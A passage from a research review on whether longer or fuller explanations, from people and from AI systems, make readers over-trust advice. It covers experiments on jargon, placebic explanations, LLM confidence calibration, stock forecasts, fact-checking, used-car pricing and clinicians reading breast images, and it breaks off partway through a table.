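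The low score for one-step chains is arguably the more useful result. Adding a middle step raised the rating by 0.85 points, more than any change in structure did, even though the step was a fact about an imaginary machine that no one could check. Still, a person who calls a longer chain more complete is right, since it contains more information. The experiments did not measure whether participants believed the longer chain more.

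Korman and Khemlani mention an earlier experiment that comes closer to measuring belief. Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005) asked people why a package had failed to arrive. People rated "The package went astray because it had the wrong address" as more probable than "The package went astray". This is the conjunction error again, in an explanation. The longer sentence explains why the package went astray, and people seem to have treated that as a reason to think it was true.

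Each symptom or test result in the 2015 study's long list pointed to the diagnosis separately, so the list did not form a chain. One of the clinicians asked for an account of how the disorder produces one test result. If Korman and Khemlani are right, a short account of this kind might feel more complete than a much longer list of findings.

Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) used explanations from ordinary life rather than explanations of invented machines. Many came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers to difficult questions. The questions included why college tuition has gone up and why trained doctors sometimes catch Ebola from their patients. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, participants rated each explanation on its quality and 20 other characteristics.

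The less complete people found an explanation, the lower they rated its quality. The correlation was −0.65, so ratings of incompleteness account for about 42% of the variation in ratings of quality. A passage quoted in Improbable Research's *People’s preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017) shows that the researchers had also expected people to prefer simple explanations, but they found that people preferred complex ones.

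This kind of correlation is hard to interpret because someone who likes an answer may rate it highly on everything, including completeness, and the more complex answers on the forum may simply have been better. Zemla and colleagues therefore ran a controlled follow-up, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*. Participants read explanations with either one causal mechanism or two joined together, and preferred those with two.

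This is good evidence that saying more makes an explanation more appealing, but not that people are wrong to prefer fuller explanations. Tuition may well have gone up for two reasons, and someone who wants to understand the increase is better off knowing both. Two mechanisms are less likely to both be true than either one alone (the conjunction rule), but the participants were rating quality, and an explanation that is slightly more likely to be wrong can still be better. Tversky and Kahneman make a similar point about forecasts. A prediction that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is more useful than one of 3% to 12%, though it is more likely to be wrong.

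### Do people prefer simple explanations instead?

Other experiments have found the opposite preference. In the experiments by Lombrozo mentioned earlier, people preferred an explanation with one cause to one with several, even when the latter was more probable. A typical problem describes a patient with two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that cause one each. People tend to favour the single disease.

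Neuroscience News' *Human Mind Prefers Simple Explanations Over Complex Truths* (2025) reports three studies, with 982 people in total, in which Vrantsidis and Lombrozo looked for the reason. They suspected that people pay attention to the causes described as present in an explanation and neglect those described as absent. The explanation "disease A, and neither B nor C" contains three claims, but people may treat it as containing only one.

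An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose disease A always causes both symptoms, B always causes one and C always causes the other. In a certain group of patients, A has a prior probability of 40%, B and C have 60% each, and the three occur independently. Someone who ignores absences will compare these two numbers:

- A: 0.40
- B and C: 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

The single disease looks slightly more likely. With the absences included, the comparison is different:

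- A, without B or C: 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.064
- B and C, without A: 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.216

The explanation with two diseases is now more than three times as likely. B and C are unlikely to be absent in this group, so anyone who overlooks their absence will greatly overrate the simple explanation. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people tended to ignore absent causes in this way. The unwarranted preference for simplicity weakened when the problem made the absences matter, for instance by describing them as causes with their own effects.

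These findings conflict with Zemla's less than they seem to, because "simple" has more than one meaning. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo measure simplicity by the number of causes that an explanation says are present. A long chain with one starting point is still simple by that measure, so a preference for few causes would be consistent with the results for Korman and Khemlani's chains and for the package with the wrong address.

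A preference for simpler explanations does not fit Zemla's follow-up, in which people preferred two mechanisms to one. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains, which could account for that result. A single cause may seem too simple for an event as complicated as the rise in college tuition, while one disease seems enough to explain a pair of symptoms.

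The tasks may also differ in whether their explanations compete. Two mechanisms behind tuition can work together, so the second adds to the first. In the disease problems, once one disease accounts for both symptoms, there is less reason to look for others. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* notes that Occam's razor recommends the simpler hypothesis only when all other things are equal, which they rarely are with real explanations. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* questions whether people care about simplicity for its own sake or whether other factors produce the preference.

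None of these proposals is conclusive, but together they make it hard to defend a general rule that adding to an explanation makes it more convincing. A second suspected disease and a second sentence about the first disease both make an explanation longer, and people may well react to them in opposite ways.

### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

The extra mechanism in Zemla's follow-up was informative, so a better test of completeness bias would add words that explain nothing, such as technical jargon. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, by Cruz and Lombrozo, reports nine experiments of this kind with 6,698 people.

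The researchers began with circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain. One question was why scented candles cause bladder cancer. The plain answer was that burning the candles changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to bladder cancer. A second version added in brackets that this meant "changing base excision repair". A third replaced some of the plain words with the technical term, which kept the length about the same. They then repeated the experiment with explanations that gave part of the mechanism, and with complete ones that described each step.

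Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how satisfying it was. The table gives the average rating for the plain version and how much jargon changed it.

| Explanation | People | Plain version | Jargon added | Jargon in place of plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 737 | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Part of the mechanism | 734 | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Complete | 733 | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |

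Jargon made bad explanations more satisfying, but it either had no clear effect on better ones (the changes of −0.02 and −0.08 could easily be due to chance) or made them less satisfying. Length was not the whole reason, since jargon raised the rating of circular explanations by 0.40 without making them longer (last column). Cruz and Lombrozo cite earlier experiments on neuroscience, mathematics and other natural sciences in which technical language also helped poor or circular explanations most, and extra length did not fully account for the effect.

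People did not think they understood the jargon. They never found an explanation more comprehensible with it, and in most comparisons they found the explanation less comprehensible. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. To test this, they asked 1,014 people how many gaps each explanation had. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and people who saw fewer gaps were also more satisfied.

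People still found circular explanations with jargon more satisfying than the plain versions when the jargon was invented. In one explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, for example, the researchers replaced "hydrolysis" with the meaningless word "dryholysis". The result held when 1,012 people read the explanations as social media posts and each person saw only one version. Jargon made the writer seem more like an expert in both circular and complete explanations, but only the circular ones became more satisfying, so perceived expertise alone cannot explain the effect.

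The effect partly disappeared when people had to use what they had read. After trying to write their own explanation, participants lowered their ratings of circular explanations with jargon by 0.42 points and slightly raised their ratings of those without it. Most had not retained the jargon. Among the 374 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 78% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained no technical terms.

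Of all the studies here, these come closest to demonstrating completeness bias, because people liked an explanation better when it included extra words that had no bearing on whether it was true. But the effect has limits that matter for decision support. A circular explanation with added jargon still scored only about 3.5, below the plain explanations that gave part of the mechanism. The participants were also laypeople, reading about subjects the researchers had chosen because they were unfamiliar. A doctor who knows what hydrolysis is would be harder to impress with "dryholysis", though a general practitioner reading about rare disorders of the inner ear may be closer to a layperson.

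### Reasons that give no information

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives no information about the decision. For example, a program might tell a user that it chose an answer because its calculations led to that answer. Unlike jargon, such an explanation doesn't look like specialist knowledge. The name comes from "placebo", and researchers on AI explanations trace the idea to work by Langer and colleagues in 1978.

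*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) reports that Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that placebic explanations, which give only an empty reason, can affect trust in AI systems about as much as real explanations do. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shymanski and colleagues (2025) found that users were as satisfied with placebic explanations as with ones they could act on. Both results concern what people say about a system, and neither shows that placebic explanations make people follow bad advice.

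Lukassen and colleagues added a test of placebic explanations to their experiments on forecasts of a household's electricity use. A language model turned the data behind each forecast into a readable explanation, and a judge then estimated how far off the forecast was. In the first experiment, judges who saw only the forecast and its inputs were right 35.8% of the time and rated their confidence at 3.33 out of 5. With figures on the system's accuracy and the weight of each input, they were right 41.7% of the time, with a confidence of 3.81. When they also had a written explanation, they were right 39.2% of the time, with a confidence of 3.92.

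None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The last small rise in confidence wasn't significant either, so in this experiment the figures raised confidence more than the prose did. Lukassen and colleagues conclude from the placebic test that text raises confidence regardless of its content. In another experiment, explanations made the judges worse at noticing when abnormal inputs had made a forecast unreliable.

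However, the judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for human readers without expertise. Text may make a model's judgments more favorable for reasons that have nothing to do with human psychology, so these results are at most a reason to run the same test on people.

Spillner and colleagues recorded what people chose as well as what they said. Each of their 80 participants judged ten songs that had finished either first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest between 1980 and 1998. Participants read the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of music and guessed the result. They then saw the predictions of a fictitious AI system called ABBA-cadabra and could change their answers. The researchers set the predictions so that half were wrong and roughly half disagreed with each participant's guesses.

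Half of the participants also saw what the researchers call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have nothing to do with how the prediction came about. To make them, the researchers picked a line from the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT explain why that line pointed to a winner or a loser. One explanation praised the singer's emotive delivery, although the researchers had told participants that the system knew only the artist, country and lyrics. No participant remarked on mistakes like this, and most of those who commented found the explanations at least somewhat plausible.

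People switched to the system's answer in only 8% of the cases in which it disagreed with them, whether or not they were given explanations. When the system was right, both groups switched 11% of the time. When it was wrong, people switched 9% of the time without an explanation and 7% with one. Seven of the 40 people with explanations changed at least one answer, compared with ten of the 40 without.

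Those numbers are too small to show that bogus explanations are harmless. With explanations, the share of people who switched could be anywhere from 25 percentage points lower to 10 points higher, based on a rough 95% confidence interval. The group with explanations also got more of its first guesses right (70% against 63%), so it had less reason to defer. Committing to an answer first may also have made people reluctant to change it.

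The group given explanations scored higher on the trust questionnaire, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people filled it in, and the difference was not significant. If the difference is real, the explanations made people report more trust in the system without making them more willing to follow it.

### Ratings and choices with something at stake

Most of the experiments in this section collected only the kind of answer that the Eurovision questionnaire did. Participants rated how satisfying, complete or probable something was, and nothing depended on their answers. Cruz and Lombrozo acknowledge that their own work measured judgments of explanations and not their use in real decisions. This matters because someone who finds an explanation satisfying but still asks for a second opinion has not over-relied on it. In their work, jargon made circular explanations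 more satisfying, but it also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true.

Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose a sequence that would win them $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence looks more like the output of a mostly green die, but it cannot appear unless the shorter one does, and at any given point in the rolls the extra green cuts its chance by a third. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, as did 62% of those who only imagined the bet.

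An extra detail can still appeal to people when they have a real incentive. Asking people to bet did reduce the error in the Linda problem. Of 60 students, 56% bet an imaginary $10 that Linda was a feminist bank teller, compared with the 85% who had called that option more probable. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that a bet makes people think about the cases in which one option would pay and the other would not.

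Students who bet on the wrong sequence lost the chance to win $25, but the internists had nothing to lose because they were ranking symptoms for a patient described on paper. The internists also had no advice to accept or reject, so their answers cannot be used to calculate a rate of overreliance or self-reliance. Measuring those rates requires an experiment in which some of the advice is wrong and people have to decide whether to follow it. Of the studies described here, only the one about Eurovision songs did this with human participants.

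## Experiments that vary how much an AI system explains

The Eurovision experiment compared an explanation with none. To test whether fuller explanations make people follow advice more often, researchers have to give some people a fuller explanation of the same advice than others get. Several experiments outside medicine have done something close to this, using stock forecasts, quiz questions, reasoning puzzles, news articles, used cars and hotel bookings.

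### Stock forecasts with short and long explanations

The oldest of these experiments, reported by Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, was prompted by concern that people relied too much on their own judgment. The researchers noted that companies often ignored good forecasting software, and that students in earlier experiments had kept overruling a system even when they could see that it outperformed them and they had money at stake. They wanted to know what sort of explanation would persuade people to accept a forecast unchanged.

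The participants were 116 business students from a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each student saw 30 graphs of stock prices, and each graph came with two forecasts for the next period. The point forecast was a single price, and the interval forecast was a range that should contain the price 95% of the time. In one example, a stock stood at 4,276 lira in week 25, and the system predicted 3,630 for week 26, with a range from 2,530 to 4,730. Students could keep both forecasts or replace either with their own.

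Short explanations were about a line and a half long, and long ones were four to five lines. The short explanation for one stock was that a new government subsidy had caused a recent rise, that the rise was excessive and that the price would drop. The long version added that the subsidy covered some of the company's products, that the government had announced it in week 20, and that the trend was visible in the graph. The researchers also varied the tone by writing that the subsidy "certainly" caused the rise or that it "may have" done so. This gave four groups of 28 to 30 students.

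The researchers had generated the prices from a trend and random noise, then presented them as real stock prices. The subsidy did not exist, and the extra details had no bearing on whether the forecast was right, but the students had no way of knowing that.

| | Short, cautious | Short, confident | Long, cautious | Long, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecasts changed | 42.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 41.3% |
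| Average change to the point forecast | 4.7% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Interval forecasts changed | 50.7% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 54.2% |
| Average change to the interval's width | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.9% | 13.7% |

For point forecasts, neither the length nor the tone of the explanation had a detectable effect on how often students changed the forecasts or by how much. For interval forecasts, length alone had no detectable effect either. Students changed 55% of the intervals that came with long explanations and 54% of those with short ones, a tiny difference in the opposite direction to what the researchers had hypothesized, which was that long explanations persuade more.

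The effect of explanation length on how many intervals students changed seemed to depend on tone (*p* = 0.011 for the interaction). Students changed fewer intervals with long explanations than with short ones when the tone was confident, but more when it was cautious. They left intervals unchanged most often when the explanation was short and cautious, so the abstract's conclusion that long, confident explanations work best holds for the size of the changes but not for how often students made them.

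Even the interaction is doubtful. The test treats 3,480 forecasts as independent, but each student judged 30 of them, and some students probably like to tinker more than others. A standard correction divides the test statistic by 1 + 29*r*, where *r* is the correlation between two decisions by the same student. A correlation just over 0.02 would lift the *p*-value above 5%, and the real one is very likely higher. The paper's group sizes are also inconsistent. The method section lists 28 students in the group with long, confident explanations, but the results table implies 30.

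One class of 47 students also rated how helpful each explanation was. They changed 27% of the point forecasts when they found the explanation helpful, 41% when they saw no real value in it, and 55% when they found it misleading. Gönül and colleagues conclude that designers should focus on how informative an explanation is, not how long or confident it is. This advice is plausible, but the ratings support it only weakly, because students rated each explanation while looking at the forecast, and someone who already agreed with the forecast would probably find the explanation more helpful.

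The experiment measures acceptance but doesn't distinguish overreliance from good judgement. Forecasts vary in accuracy rather than being right or wrong, so a student who changes one might make it more or less accurate.

### Confidence in a language model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared how sure a language model is of its answer with how sure people are of it after reading the model's explanation. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that runs from high-school to professional level, and short-answer questions from a trivia collection. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each judged 40 answers.

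A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the researchers used these probabilities to measure the model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they took the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other three. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability of "true". Participants read the question, the answer and the explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

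Confidence can go wrong in two ways. It can be too high or too low overall, which is a failure of *calibration*. The researchers measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted judgements into bins by confidence, compared average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were actually right, and averaged the differences:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |confidence_m − accuracy_m|

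Here n_m is the number of judgements in bin *m* and N is the total. Suppose a person is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% sure of another 50, of which 50% are right. Her error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

Confidence can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is a failure of *discrimination*. The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If someone becomes ten points more confident in every answer, her calibration changes but her AUC stays the same. AUC therefore serves much the same purpose for confidence ratings as 1 − *u* − *o* does for decisions.

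The *calibration gap* is the difference between the model's calibration error and people's, and the *discrimination gap* is the difference between their AUCs. The first experiment measured both gaps with 122 people and the models' default explanations.

| Model and questions | Share of answers right | Model's AUC | People's AUC | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
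| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. People were also much worse calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were overconfident. Those who thought they knew the subject were about as poorly calibrated as those who didn't. With GPT-3.5, people who rated their own expertise above 50% had a calibration error of 0.289, against 0.292 for everyone else.

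Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, which is why the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. A person who knew from experience that a chatbot is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on these questions. All three models are also old, and the same confidence would be more accurate with a model that makes fewer mistakes.

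#### The effect of length

In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers in nine versions, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated confidence. The researchers got long explanations by giving the model no instruction about length, and short ones by telling it to use as few words as possible. The shortest answers gave no reasons, only a line such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

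| Median number of words | Long | Short | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95 | 24 | 9 |

Each person saw each question only once, but across participants every question appeared about equally often in each version, so the long explanations did not come with better answers.

People were more confident after a long explanation than after a short one. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times more probable if length made a difference than if it made none. Short explanations also raised confidence compared with no reasons, and the evidence for this was stronger, with a Bayes factor above 100.

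The longer explanations did not help people spot wrong answers. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence of no difference. Steyvers and colleagues infer that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. People may instead have read carefully but lacked the knowledge to find the flaws, in which case any fluent argument would have raised their confidence.

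Confidence is a form of trust rather than reliance. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also picked their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, the model's answer was right in 39% of cases and theirs in 33%. Combined with the models' overall accuracy, these figures imply that people accepted roughly 78% of wrong answers and rejected roughly 14% of right ones. That is a lot of overreliance, but the figures pool all the explanations. The finding about length concerns confidence, so it does not establish that people adopted more wrong answers when the explanation was longer.

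#### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Participants responded strongly to the stated level of confidence. They gave lower estimates when the model said it was not sure than when it said it was somewhat sure, and higher ones when it said it was sure, for all three models. In the experiment, this wording had nothing to do with how sure the model really was. The researchers then asked what would have happened if it had:

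- If the model's confidence is at or below a threshold θ₁, it says that it is not sure.
- If its confidence is between θ₁ and a higher threshold θ₂, it says that it is somewhat sure.
- If its confidence is above θ₂, it says that it is sure.

They applied this rule to the existing data, keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to follow it. In those judgements, people had lower calibration error and higher AUC than with default explanations for all three models. The evidence for better discrimination was very strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini (Bayes factors above 100) and moderate for PaLM 2 (6.5).

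This was a simulation, so nobody used a system whose wording was reliable. People might rely on such wording more once they learned it was reliable, or stop noticing it after a few hundred answers. Instructing GPT-3.5 to sound unsure also changed the reasons it gave. In one question, the correct answer was that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to express doubt, GPT-3.5 suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible. Some of the effect could therefore come from the arguments rather than the opening words.

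Better-matched wording made it easier for people to tell that an answer was doubtful. Their answers to the multiple-choice questions still did not improve, because they did not know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A doctor warned about a doubtful diagnosis, by contrast, can order another test or ask a colleague.

### Length and catching mistakes

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people catch errors. They gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with a GPT-5 answer containing step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion, and asked them to judge whether the answer was correct. One question was whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies assumes that free speech was not always important to democracy.

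Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so the last line contradicted what came before it. They expected medium-length responses to work best, partly because an earlier study of AI help with note-taking had found better test results with moderate help than with a lot.

The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words. The researchers sorted them into thirds by length and estimated how often people judged each kind correctly. Converted into the two error rates, the estimates are:

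| Length of response | Wrong responses accepted (*o*) | Right responses rejected (*u*) | 1 − *u* − *o* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 75.5% | 28.5% | −4.0% |
| Medium | 45.8% | 18.9% | 35.3% |
| Long | 69.3% | 20.5% | 10.2% |

If these numbers are right, medium responses were better in both respects, so there was no trade-off. People with long responses accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people with short ones, which also contradicts the idea that overreliance grows steadily with length.

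The researchers did not set the length of any response. GPT-5 wrote more for some questions than for others, and each question appeared at only one length. Only seven responses were wrong, an average of two or three at each length. An obvious contradiction in one or two of the wrong medium responses could produce the whole pattern. The statistical model allows for differences in difficulty between questions, but with so few questions it cannot separate those differences from an effect of length. Its 95% intervals for how often wrong responses were accepted are wide, at 29% to 64% for medium responses and 51% to 83% for long ones.

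The type of error also limits what one can conclude. Participants could catch it by comparing the conclusion with the reasoning, without solving the problem, and some remarked that the answer switched at the end. AI systems can also produce mistaken reasoning and a mistaken conclusion that are consistent with each other, and a reader can't catch those errors by looking for a contradiction.

#### Checking answers against an article, passages or an AI explanation

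Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave people a way to check the facts themselves. Their 162 participants reviewed answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For an article on the capercaillie, a large grouse, the answers covered where the study took place, what technology it used, what threatens the bird, and what the researchers found and recommended. About 30% of the answers they saw were wrong, including one that placed a Scottish study in Canada.

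One group could open the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm picked as the best match for the answer. A third saw a language model's explanation, without the article.

Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the passages and 80.8% with the AI explanation, differences that could be due to chance. The kinds of mistakes people made differed much more. If people accept a share *a* of right answers and a share *w* of wrong ones, their acceptance rate is 0.7*a* + 0.3*w* and their accuracy is 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *w*). The paper reports both rates, so one can estimate how often people rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones.

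| What people saw | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (*o*) | Right answers rejected (*u*) | 1 − *u* − *o* | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 26% | 9% | 65% | 45.8 |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 19% | 16% | 65% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 60% | 2% | 39% | 25.4 |

People with AI explanations rejected almost no right answers but accepted more than half of the wrong ones. They became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is more harmful than just accepting more answers overall. Irons and colleagues found that this group caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups.

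The trade-off between showing people the whole article and showing them three paragraphs was milder, much like the one in the 2015 study of clinicians. People with the whole article accepted more correct and more incorrect answers, and told the two apart about as well as people with three paragraphs. People with three paragraphs may have rejected answers when the text did not contain enough to confirm them.

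It would be a mistake to conclude that more text leads to overreliance. The article was by far the longest thing anyone read, and people who had it accepted far fewer wrong answers than those who read an AI explanation. What set the explanation apart was that it argued for a verdict. The researchers had asked the model to justify the answer, whether or not it was right, but told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and say whether it was correct. Accepting an answer after an apparent second opinion is fairly reasonable. (The model sometimes ignored its instructions and pointed out that an answer was wrong, so consistently one-sided explanations might have done more damage.)

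The paper also reports that having long answers to check made inappropriate reliance on AI explanations worse. For single facts, such as a location, people judged answers about equally accurately in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with AI explanations accepted more answers and judged them less accurately than people with the article. This analysis was exploratory. The lists and summaries were also harder to check as well as longer, so complexity may matter more than length.

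### Showing more of how the system reached its advice

A system can also explain more by showing more of its intermediate results, which makes the explanation more complete in Kulesza and colleagues' sense. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the used-car experiment mentioned earlier, varied both whether participants saw intermediate results and whether they received written explanations. Its 240 participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times: from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. All participants saw the overall verdict, and half also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. Half of each group also received written reasons for the verdicts they saw.

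The system was right about 75% of the cars. The paper publishes the outcomes for all four groups, from which the error rates follow:

| What people saw | Wrong advice accepted (*o*) | Right advice rejected (*u*) | 1 − *u* − *o* | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 56.2% | 32.2% | 11.6% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.6% | 27.9% | 8.5% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with reasons | 60.0% | 28.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
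| All verdicts with reasons | 64.6% | 22.6% | 12.8% | 66.9% |

When the system explained the most, people rejected correct advice less often and accepted wrong advice more often than when it explained the least. Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice hardly changed. They made more correct decisions mainly because they followed the system's advice more often and it was usually right.

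With the separate verdicts, people followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, versus 69.8% without them; *p* = 0.004) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% versus 41.9%; *p* = 0.040). Among the experiments here that recorded decisions, this is the clearest evidence that showing more of a system's work can both increase overreliance and reduce self-reliance.

The effect appeared only when the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. People took the agreement as confirmation, which is usually sensible. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, and they did not tell participants this. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change what people did.

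The written reasons gave a more favourable result, raising acceptance of right advice without a measurable fall in the rejection of wrong advice. In these measurements, that is an exception to the trade-off, but the evidence is limited. Because the system was right three times out of four, participants made 2,880 decisions about right advice and only 960 about wrong advice, so the experiment could detect a benefit much more easily than a harm. The 95% interval for the effect on rejecting wrong advice is compatible with a fall from 40% to roughly 31%, or a rise to roughly 44%. The researchers caution against reading the result as a sign that explanations help people recognise bad advice.

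### When the number of words makes no difference

Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, also found that an explanation's content can matter more than its length. They studied 529 people choosing an instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna. A recommender offered each person four options that fitted their stated preferences about equally well. Two of the options had a mark of sustainability, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate. A language model explained each recommendation in two sentences totalling at most 50 words.

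In the baseline group, the explanations covered only the person's preferences. The other three groups also saw a badge on the sustainable options, and their explanations included sustainability. One group's explanation just named a hotel's certificate, another group read about the benefit for future generations, and the third read that many guests had chosen the hotel for its certificate.

| Type of explanation | Average number of words |
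|---|---|
| Preferences only | 34.1 |
| Sustainability stated plainly | 29.0 |
| Sustainability described as a benefit | 37.2 |
| Sustainability linked to what others chose | 36.7 |

Stating the fact plainly left choices about the same as in the baseline group. Describing the benefit raised the share of people who chose a sustainable option to 69%, and mentioning other customers raised it to 67%. These two persuasive versions were also the longest, but the researchers found that length did not predict choice.

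Plain statements improved people's opinion of the explanations but did not change what people chose. Anyone who had collected only ratings would have concluded that plain disclosure worked.

The finding about length is weaker evidence than it seems. Average explanation lengths differed by only about eight words, compared with about 80 between the long and short GPT-3.5 explanations in the quiz experiment. A comparison over such a narrow range could easily miss an effect that appears with longer texts. Length also depended largely on the message, since describing a benefit takes more words than naming a certificate. Halimeh and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for length would remove part of what they were studying.

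The choice also differs from a diagnosis because all four options suited the customer, so no recommendation was wrong and nobody could over-rely on one. The experiment does show that an explanation can steer people by appealing to benefits or to what others do without being much longer, so a limit on length would not prevent this.

### Which designs separate length from content

None of these experiments lengthened an explanation without also changing its content, so none can isolate the effect of length. They differ in what else changed along with length.

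| Experiment | How length varied | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gönül and colleagues | The researchers set it | Minor details of an invented story |
| Steyvers and colleagues | The researchers set it | The reasons, which the model wrote anew for each length |
| Friedman and colleagues | The model's responses happened to differ | The question and the reasoning it called for |
| Irons and colleagues | It differed with the type of support | Whether people saw evidence or an argument |
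| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | It grew as the system showed more | The number of verdicts and the reasons for them |
| Halimeh and colleagues | It differed slightly with the message | The type of appeal |

The experiment with stock forecasts has the cleanest comparison of texts, because the short explanations summarized the long ones and left out only fictional details. The researchers found no overall effect of length, but the long version was only a few lines longer, and the participants were students who had taken a course in making such forecasts.

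The quiz experiment did not hold content fixed, but it has a different strength: it measured whether the extra content helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and found that it did not. The answers were also the same at each length, so greater accuracy could not justify the rise in confidence. This comes close to the test for completeness bias set out at the start, except that the outcome was confidence rather than a decision.

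The difference between the two results could come from the participants, the task or the amount of text. Students of forecasting could look at the graph and form their own view, while people answering professional-level exam questions had little besides the explanation to rely on. If this accounts for the difference, the length of an explanation should matter most to people who cannot check the advice, but neither experiment varied how easily people could check it.

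A better experiment would compare at least three explanations of the same advice: a short one, the same one padded with uninformative text, and one as long as the padded version that adds relevant facts. If people accept more wrong advice with the padded version than with the short one, length itself is persuasive. If acceptance rises only with the added facts, people are responding to content, and the analysis should then check whether it rises as much for wrong advice as for right advice. Half of the advice should be wrong, so the experiment can detect harm as easily as benefit, and participants should answer once before they see the advice.

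## Experiments with clinicians

None of the clinical experiments below uses that three-way design, but most include wrong advice, and several separately report how clinicians responded to right and wrong advice. Unlike most quiz participants, clinicians have training they can check an explanation against. If fuller explanations mainly persuade people who can't check the advice, the trade-off from the 2015 study should be weaker among specialists than among doctors working outside their field.

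Only some of these experiments varied how much explanation clinicians received. Others compared an explanation with none, or one form of explanation with another, so they can show that explanations persuade clinicians, but not that longer ones persuade them more.

### Adding detail one step at a time

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) is the most direct test of adding detail to AI explanations. In the study, 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They first worked alone, then used four versions of an AI system, with ten images for each version. The first version gave only a diagnosis. The second added the probability of each possible diagnosis, the third added the location of the tumour, and the fourth marked areas of high and low confidence within that location.

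Clinicians rated how much they agreed with each suggestion and gave their own diagnosis if they disagreed. The system had been 81% accurate in development, so about one in five suggestions would have been wrong if the images were typical.

| What the system showed | Clinicians' accuracy | Agreement (5-point scale) | Ease of understanding (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% | 3.22 | 3.18 |
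| Plus probabilities | 74.1% | 3.17 | 2.89 |
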